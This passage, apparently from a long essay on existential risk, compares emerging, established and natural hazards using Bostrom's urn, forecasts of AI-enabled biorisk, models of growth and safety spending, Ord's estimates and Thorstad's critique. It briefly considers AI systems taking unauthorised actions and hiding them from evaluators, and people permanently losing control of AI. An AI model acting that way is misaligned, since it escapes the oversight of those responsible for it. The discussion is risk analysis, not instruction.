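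Publishing papers on genetics is very different from being able to end civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. His model also assumes a weapon that never fails once someone uses it, and nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible. He has no data for p. The disaster in his model is the loss of the ability to communicate with other worlds, which survivors might regain. His calculation is best read as a warning that if thousands of people had access to a weapon like this, almost any plausible value of p would be too high.

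### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

The obvious kind of black ball is a technology that would let individuals cause mass destruction, but Bostrom also describes others. A weapon might give a great advantage to whichever state strikes first. A profitable activity might do only slight harm each time but ruin the world if billions of people did it. An experiment might have a hidden danger that even careful people would miss.

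The hypothesis implies disaster only if technological development continues until someone draws the black ball and the world remains in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

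The long-run risk of drawing a black ball from the urn depends heavily on whether the chance per invention stays constant or falls. If every invention had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one would be 9.5 per cent after 1,000 inventions and 63 per cent after 10,000, and would keep approaching certainty. If the chance per invention started at 1 in 10,000 but fell by 1 per cent with each invention, the chance of ever drawing one would not exceed about 1 per cent. Even if disaster were certain eventually, it might not be likely before 2100.

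He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Either would be a global catastrophe, but many such disasters would not be existential.

Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that reducing the number of malicious people would help much. In the many-actors model, halving p roughly halves a small risk. But he thinks we have little idea whether ruining civilisation with a new technology would take one person or thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number required lies between the old number and the new one. That interval spans a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities range over three to six powers of ten, the risk falls by 5 to 10 per cent, which matches his figure.

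His general solution is much stronger policing and global government, including, in one scenario, cameras that everyone wears around the neck. Cirkovic warns in a reply that more surveillance and policing might radicalise people, and so increase the number who want to cause harm.

### One technology speeding another

Inventions can also make other inventions easier. Bostrom compares inventions to balls in an urn, some of them joined by elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others with it. Of these links, forecasters have studied the one between AI and biology most closely.

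Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

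The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5 per cent now, because people who thought the test would be difficult might reasonably change their minds about the test instead of the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The group was different and the question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but there was no sign of a fivefold increase. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more.

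These forecasters had also predicted that 27 per cent of the novices using AI would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, about five times the actual share. After learning the result, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models how AI could raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In its scenario, AI enables another 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1 per cent per year. This adds 12,000 expected deaths per year, implying an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

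These numbers are not estimates of existential risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set their threshold for a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths, a thousand times the toll of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

### Competition and late safeguards

Competition can lead careful people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1940s had found a 1 per cent chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed another ten years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany might not wait.

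AI developers may face a similar choice. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A safety precaution that takes two years would therefore be hard to justify to anyone mainly concerned with staying ahead.

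People also tend to develop safeguards after the danger appears, because they must usually understand a threat before they can defend against it. Sotos lists the steps for an engineered disease: detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, and distribute them. All of this has to happen before the disease takes hold. Even then, another agent might require another remedy. Defences that work against many agents, such as cleaner indoor air, avoid part of this problem because people can put them in place in advance.

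### Forces that could lower the rates

#### Defensive technology

A good defence can offset a large increase in the number of actors. If screening DNA orders stopped nine in ten attempts, p would effectively fall tenfold, and the risk from 1,000 actors in the example would drop from 63 to 9.5 per cent. The risk would return to 63 per cent if the number of actors reached 10,000, so the defence has to keep improving.

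The forecasters in Williams and colleagues' survey expected safeguards to reduce the risk greatly. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent per year. With protections against misuse of the AI models and a legal requirement to screen customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the original estimate of 0.3 per cent. The lower figure assumes that the safeguards work as intended, but a leaked model or a supplier outside the law could weaken them.

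Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. It can help even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because a vaccine that arrives a year before a threat is far more useful than one that arrives a year after.

#### Learning from accidents

Smaller accidents can prompt reforms before a catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next serious event in some field has a 1 per cent chance of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a smaller accident. Without reforms, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next twenty events is 18 per cent. If each accident leads to reforms that cut the next event's chance of being a catastrophe by a tenth, the chance over twenty events falls to about 8 per cent.

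Learning from an accident depends on people recognising it and changing what they do. Sotos cites a pandemic in the late 1970s caused by a microbe that a laboratory had preserved, whose descendants were still infecting people thirty years later. Research on dangerous pathogens continued despite this clear warning about laboratory safety. Learning also fails if the technology changes so much that the next accident has a different cause.

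#### Wealth spent on safety

Richer societies can afford to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this idea into a model in which the annual rate of existential catastrophe is

rate = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that consumption they keep after paying for safety. The constant k sets the scale, and β is larger than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend the same share on safety, the rate doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount and spend all the extra wealth on safety, x halves, and the rate becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was.

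People in the model choose to spend that much if each increase in wealth adds little enough to their wellbeing, because safety then becomes a better use of money than further consumption. They accept new risks while they are poor, then pay to reduce the danger once they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their main example, the risk is about 0.1 per cent per year today, climbs to about 0.18 per cent over the next 25 years, and then declines.

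These numbers are illustrative. The starting rate comes from an often-cited figure by the economist Nicholas Stern, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see. The more serious weakness is that the model assumes a single planner makes every decision. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version, objected that countries will spend money on dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also lists lack of coordination as something that could stop the risk from falling. The model leaves out competition, which is one of the main reasons to worry about AI, so it is too optimistic about the technology that matters most here.

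Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth usually lowers the total risk over all time, because humanity spends fewer years at each dangerous stage. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero. This holds only if safety measures keep up with dangerous technology. In one of their counterexamples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and catastrophe becomes certain.

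Their conclusion may not apply to the risk before 2100 either. In an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones, the danger comes from developing each new technology, like a turn of Russian roulette, and not from living with it. Faster growth then leaves the total risk unchanged but brings more of it into this century. Jones returned to the trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where he examines when society should continue rapid AI progress for its economic benefits and when it should stop.

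### The pauses, accords and laws of 2026

In 2026 some AI developers paused parts of their work, and companies and governments adopted new accords and laws. Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates "step hazard", the danger of building a more capable system, from "state hazard", the danger of keeping a system of a given capability in use. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from existing systems continues. When development resumes, the step is as dangerous as before unless people have used the time to make it safer.

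Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. Nobody can say whether that would be enough, because the time needed depends on how productive safety research is, as Gan's model shows. In his main scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger from the most capable system 57-fold. This takes about 17 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, which is feasible because the company has 30 months in total before a rival might overtake it. But if safety research were half as productive as he assumes, it would take 34 months, and the company would have to give up either the safety target or its lead.

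In the same scenario, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed. One of Gan's policies cuts it to 8 per cent, even if safety research is much less productive than he assumes. Both figures build on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. They are useful mainly for showing how much a safeguard could achieve if the initial danger were very high.

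Accords and laws could help with companies' reluctance to slow down alone. A company loses less by holding back if its rivals do the same, but one that falls behind has a reason to leave a voluntary accord. A law is harder to leave, though it binds only those within its jurisdiction. The level of risk that a rule permits also matters. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk from each company at 1 per cent per month, which would allow a risk of about 11 per cent per company over a year.

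### Signs that a rate is falling

A few years without a disaster would reveal very little about the underlying rate, because a short record is compatible with a wide range of rates. The factors that determine the rate would provide better evidence.

For engineered pathogens, these include how many people can carry out the difficult laboratory steps, how often DNA suppliers catch suspicious orders placed by testers, and how long it takes to put a defence into use after a new disease appears. Parry and colleagues' survey offers a rough way to translate the results of new laboratory trials into risk. If 5 per cent of novices using AI completed the core tasks in a repeat of the trial, the median forecaster would put the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.3 per cent if half of them did.

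Evidence that the risk from AI was falling would have to show unauthorised actions becoming rarer as systems became more capable, and independent evaluators would have to be able to look for such actions. Otherwise, a fall in reported incidents could mean that systems had become better at hiding them or that companies had stopped reporting them. Smaller arsenals and longer warning times would suggest that the risk of nuclear war was falling. For climate change, lower emissions would slow the build-up of carbon dioxide, but the concentration would keep rising until emissions had fallen much further.

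More spending on safety is weaker evidence because it measures effort rather than the reduction in danger. Gan points out that nobody has yet measured how much a month of AI safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

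## Comparing the classes over the century

To compare the classes, we first have to combine the hazards within each one. Suppose two hazards each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Adding them gives 40 per cent, but that counts the cases in which both would happen twice. Humanity is safe only if it escapes both, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the combined risk is 36 per cent. For any number of hazards,

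P(catastrophe from at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The rule assumes that the hazards are independent. If the two hazards in the example always happened together, the combined risk would be only 20 per cent, and if each ruled out the other, it would be 40 per cent. For risks of a few per cent or less, adding them gives almost the same answer as the rule, so a class's share of the total is roughly its risk divided by the sum for all the classes.

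Risk estimates can be compared directly only if they refer to the same outcome and the same period. Hellman's estimate of the chance of a nuclear war can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that people permanently lose power to AI by 2070, because most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes and the two estimates cover different periods.

### How wrong would Ord have to be?

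Ord's figures all estimate the chance of existential catastrophe over the same hundred years. He gives 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which combine to 13 per cent. He gives 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which combine to 0.3 per cent. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions together add 0.01 per cent. On these figures, emerging technologies account for about 98 per cent of the risk.

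Ord's estimate of 13% for the emerging risks is 43 times his 0.3% for the established ones and 1,300 times his 0.01% for the natural ones. If the other figures are right, he must have overestimated the emerging risks by those factors for them to equal the established and natural risks, respectively. Ord allows for errors of a factor of three. Even if the emerging figures were too high by that factor and the established ones too low by it, the emerging risks would still be almost five times as large as the established ones.

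These sums leave out some of the risks Ord lists. Natural pandemics would add another 0.01 per cent to the natural class and cut the ratio from 1,300 to 650. His "other" and unforeseen human-caused risks, at 1 in 50 and 1 in 30, combine to 5.3 per cent. Most of them probably belong with emerging technologies, but dystopias and aliens don't fit neatly. Even if none of them counted as emerging technologies, all risks other than AI and engineered pathogens would total 5.6 per cent, less than half the 13 per cent for those two.

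### Other forecasters and other outcomes

The table repeats the comparison with and without AI, and with the medians from the 2022 tournament. Ord's rows show the risk of existential catastrophe over his hundred-year period, and the others show the risk of extinction by 2100.

| Source | AI included? | Emerging | Established | Natural, except disease | Emerging ÷ established | Emerging ÷ natural |
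|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Yes | 13% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43 | 1,300 |
| Ord | No | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 11 | 330 |
| Superforecasters | Yes | 0.39% | 0.074% | 0.0043% | 5 | 90 |
| Superforecasters | No | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0043% | 0.1 | 2 |
| Experts | Yes | 4% | 0.55% | 0.004% | 7 | 1,000 |
| Experts | No | 1% | 0.55% | 0.004% | 2 | 250 |

Emerging technologies are the riskiest class in all three sets of estimates when AI is included. Without AI, they are still the riskiest class in Ord's and the experts' estimates, but the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

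Nuclear war is the only established risk from the tournament included in the table, which makes the emerging class look larger by comparison. For the two classes to be equal in the superforecasters' estimates, climate change and other environmental damage would have to add about 0.32 percentage points, more than four times their figure for nuclear war.

A bigger problem is that the superforecasters' separate figures add up to only about 0.47 per cent, while their median for extinction from all causes is 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the total separately, and medians from different questions need not add up. But if the missing 0.53 per cent is a real risk and none of it comes from emerging technologies, their share falls to 39 per cent and the dominance claim is false. The claim holds if at least a fifth of the missing risk comes from new technologies that the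 tournament didn't ask about. The experts' figures support the claim more strongly, because emerging technologies account for 4 per cent out of their total of 6 per cent.

The order can change if the outcome is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave AI and engineered pathogens a combined 2.9 per cent by 2100, and nuclear war 4 per cent. The experts gave 15 per cent and 8 per cent respectively, so emerging technologies still ranked higher, but only because of AI. Natural disease also matters far more for this outcome. The superforecasters put it at 1 per cent, slightly above their 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens.

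### Two claims of different strength

The claim that emerging risk exceeds natural risk is the firmer of the two, at least for extinction. Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on natural risk, and that limit doesn't depend on any view about AI. Rejecting the claim would require putting the combined risk from AI and engineered pathogens at around 1 in 10,000 or less. A few people come close. James Fodor argues in *Critical review of The Precipice* that neither poses nearly as high a risk as Ord contends, and he has put the risk from AI at 0.0005 per cent. Combining that figure with the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens would make emerging and natural risk about equal. The claim is less secure for a permanent collapse of civilisation, because humanity's survival is much weaker evidence about that risk.

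The claim that emerging risk exceeds established human-caused risk has no such support. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limit offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors didn't face, which include both nuclear war and AI, so both sides of this comparison depend on judgement. The claim is more likely right than wrong for extinction, since three quite different sets of estimates support it, although the superforecasters' estimates do so only because of AI. Whether it holds for global catastrophe is an open question.

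### Objections to the comparison

#### Data on one side, opinion on the other

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no comparable count for it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. It adds that governments have to prioritise among speculative risks, and gives alien invasion as an example of one they don't worry much about.

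This is a good reason to report confidence separately from probability, and not to base a law on the difference between 3 and 10 per cent. But dropping the number for AI would not mean the risk is zero, and data on past harm can't replace it. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems instead of the future ones that people fear. An unreliable estimate can still support a ranking if reversing the ranking would take a 1,300-fold error. It gives much less support when a fivefold error would be enough, as with the superforecasters' figures for emerging and established risks.

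#### Ignorance and the optimiser's curse

A person who knows very little about a risk can easily arrive at a high estimate. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. The average is 2.2 per cent, and nine-tenths of that comes from the highest possibility. Unless there is a specific reason to take the 10 per cent seriously, the average mostly reflects the arbitrary choice of where to end the list. Carlsmith tries to give such reasons in his six steps. Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is much more open to this objection.

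When people rank uncertain risk estimates, the ones at the top tend to be too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse. The blogger titotal (2026) gives an example in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* Threat A has a true risk of 0.25 per cent and threat B a true risk of 1 per cent. An estimator puts A at 2 per cent, eight times too high, and B at 1.1 per cent, which is nearly right. The error ranks A above B. The effect also pushes well-studied hazards such as asteroids down the ranking, because people are unlikely to overestimate them a hundredfold.

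To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated an estimator ranking 100 threats, most of them extremely unlikely to cause extinction. The estimator came within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and the estimate for the top-ranked threat was typically 60,000 times too high. If Ord had overestimated the emerging risks by that much, the true figure would be about 0.0002 per cent, well below his figure for natural risk.

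The result depends mostly on the assumed errors. Among 100 errors of that size, the largest overestimate will typically be around 100,000-fold. With only ten threats and an estimator who is usually right to within a factor of ten, the largest overestimate would be about 35-fold, just short of the 43-fold needed for a tie. titotal based the size of the errors on how widely forecasters disagree, and warns that the answer could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction.

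We can partly check for the curse by looking at later estimates, because an independent estimate of a hazard that has already been picked out isn't biased by the original selection. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was 26 times lower than Ord's for AI and about 330 times lower for engineered pathogens, but almost the same as his for nuclear war. We would expect this pattern from the curse, although part of the gap comes from the tournament's narrower outcome and earlier date. The experts' estimates for AI and engineered pathogens were only about a third of Ord's. Neither group's estimates suggest an error anywhere near 60,000-fold, but most participants had probably met the earlier arguments, so their estimates weren't fully independent.

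#### Who makes the estimates

People who study existential risk usually chose the field because they think the risk is serious, and a few donors pay for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. They also argue that the field's moral outlook is unusual and affects which risks its members prioritise. For example, Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree with it.

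The choice of forecasters seems to have affected the size of the estimates more than the ranking of the risks. A much smaller share of the superforecasters than of the experts had links to effective altruism, and the superforecasters' estimate for AI was about eight times lower. But the ratio of emerging to established risk was similar, at about 5 for the superforecasters and 7 for the experts.

However, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.088 per cent for extinction from AI, less than a quarter of the whole group's. If we changed only that figure, emerging risk would be just 1.3 times the risk from nuclear war. The real ratio among these 16 people was probably higher, because the tournament's best predictors also tended to give lower estimates for nuclear war.

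#### Risks that interact

A catastrophe can have causes in more than one class. For example, a nuclear war could begin because AI-assisted surveillance had weakened deterrence. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this a "structural" risk and notes that Ord doesn't make clear whether his 10 per cent for AI includes it. Adding the estimates for AI and nuclear war would count such a war twice if both include it, and omit it if neither does.

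We can deal with this by keeping joint catastrophes separate and then checking how much their classification matters. Suppose we added to the superforecasters' figures a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from a nuclear war that AI had helped to cause. Emerging technologies would account for 86 per cent of the total risk if we counted the joint risk as emerging, and 69 per cent if we counted it as established. The claim that emerging technologies dominate would depend on this choice only if the joint risk were above about 0.31 per cent.

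We can run a similar test with Ord's estimate that great-power wars contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk. If we moved one point from the emerging class to the established one, the emerging risk would fall from 13 to 12 per cent and the established risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. The emerging risk would then be about 9 times the established risk, instead of about 43 times.

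Interactions between risks make each class's share of the total risk less precise, but the classes can still be compared. The interactions matter more for policy than for this comparison, because preventing a war between great powers could reduce the risk from several technologies at once.

#### Pinker on technological alarm

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the habit of warning about technological doom. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that a probability for an event with no precedent only measures someone's confidence. He says people inflate these numbers because frightening scenarios come easily to mind, and because those who issue warnings seem more serious than those who offer reassurance. His main example is the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet countries and businesses that had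 prepared very little also had few problems.

Y2K is fair evidence that technical experts can exaggerate, so we should trust any new alarm somewhat less. But some of the software did need fixing, and Y2K is not evidence about the many dangers that people failed to foresee. Biases such as the observation selection effect can also make estimates too low. Pinker's argument is strongest against high estimates of total risk. If experts exaggerated the risks of nuclear war and AI by the same proportion, the relative shares of the two would stay the same.

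Pinker also worries that constant warnings make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. This is a reason to present risks carefully, but, as he accepts, it has no bearing on how large they are.

### What if every century is this dangerous?

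David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a higher risk may weaken the case for reducing it, though many people assume it strengthens the case. If humanity is likely to destroy itself in a later century anyway, saving it in this one achieves much less.

His simplest model gives each century a value v and a constant risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. At 20 per cent risk per century that is worth five centuries, and at 2 per cent it is worth fifty. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and

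value of the reduction = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty, so both are worth half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century, which is a great deal but not the astronomical value that some philosophers claim. If the same effort removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20 per cent as when it is 2 per cent.

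Reducing risk is still worth fairly little under more generous assumptions. If later centuries become steadily more valuable, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century. Cutting the risk by 10 per cent in every future century is worth just over half a century.

#### The time of perils

The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Thorstad calculates what a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk were 20 per cent per century during that period and much lower afterwards.

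| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 27 | 0.1 |

The danger therefore has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left. Even a low later risk can add up over very long periods. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, illustrates his point with a risk of 0.001 per cent per thousand years, which leaves about a 0.0045 per cent chance of surviving a billion years.

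Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall in this way. He thinks that people becoming wiser and more united would not reduce it nearly enough. Some countries already have over 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting them with everyone else would multiply the number of people they have reason to protect by at most twenty. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but in the earlier version that Thorstad examined, the danger grows with consumption, whereas most people who give high estimates attribute the risk to new technology. A participant in a forum discussion of his argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suspected that the model's result comes mainly from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

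Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and eruptions. On Ord's figures, this could remove only 0.01 percentage points of risk and leave the 13 points from AI and engineered pathogens almost unchanged, since a hostile AI system or a pathogen could probably reach Mars too. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes Thorstad's view of space settlement but agrees that reducing one risk at a time won't solve the problem.

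The best reply to Thorstad concerns AI. He leaves it out, saying that the argument about it is too large for his paper, but it supplies most of the danger in the estimates he discusses. Much of that danger might come from a single transition. If people learned to control systems more capable than themselves, those systems might help them manage the other risks, and the time of perils could be short. This is speculative, and a world with many powerful AI systems might stay dangerous. But even a 5 per cent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent per century would make Thorstad's 10 per cent cut worth about eight centuries.

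Reducing existential risk could also be worthwhile for the sake of people alive now. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point this century would save an expected 80 million lives in a population of 8 billion. Thorstad accepts that benefits to the present generation may be enough to justify some projects.

His argument also affects the comparison between classes. If the far future counts for less, extinction is no longer vastly worse than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so catastrophes short of extinction deserve more weight. Suppose that each of these kills 800 million people. The superforecasters' figures then imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 37 million from nuclear war. The two totals are close, even though AI is five times as likely to cause extinction.

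### The largest risk and the first priority

Even if everyone agreed on the shares, the best use of the next dollar would depend on how much risk it would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra $1 billion would cut a 10 per cent risk by a thousandth of its size, or a 0.1 per cent risk by a fifth. Spending it on the larger risk would remove 0.01 percentage points, while spending it on the smaller one would remove 0.02, so the smaller risk should come first. Neglect matters because problems that few people have worked on often still offer cheap ways to reduce risk. If nobody can do anything about a risk, its size gives no reason to spend money on it.

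The tournament's participants seem to have distinguished between a risk's size and its priority. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risk. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, except that in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI. The institute suggests they may have thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that AI was receiving too little at the time.

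A problem's neglectedness can change much faster than its share of the risk. Nuclear risk, for example, became more neglected when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew its funding. A large problem can also be hard to act on. Ord's estimate for "other" human-caused risks is twenty times his estimate for nuclear war, but he makes several policy recommendations on nuclear weapons and none specific to any of the "other" risks.

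Work to reduce a small risk may increase a larger one. For example, someone could use an asteroid-deflection system to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord thinks that developing such a system now would be a mistake because the danger of misuse is greater than the natural danger it would remove. Finding and tracking asteroids doesn't create that danger, so it can be worth paying for even though asteroids account for almost none of the total risk.
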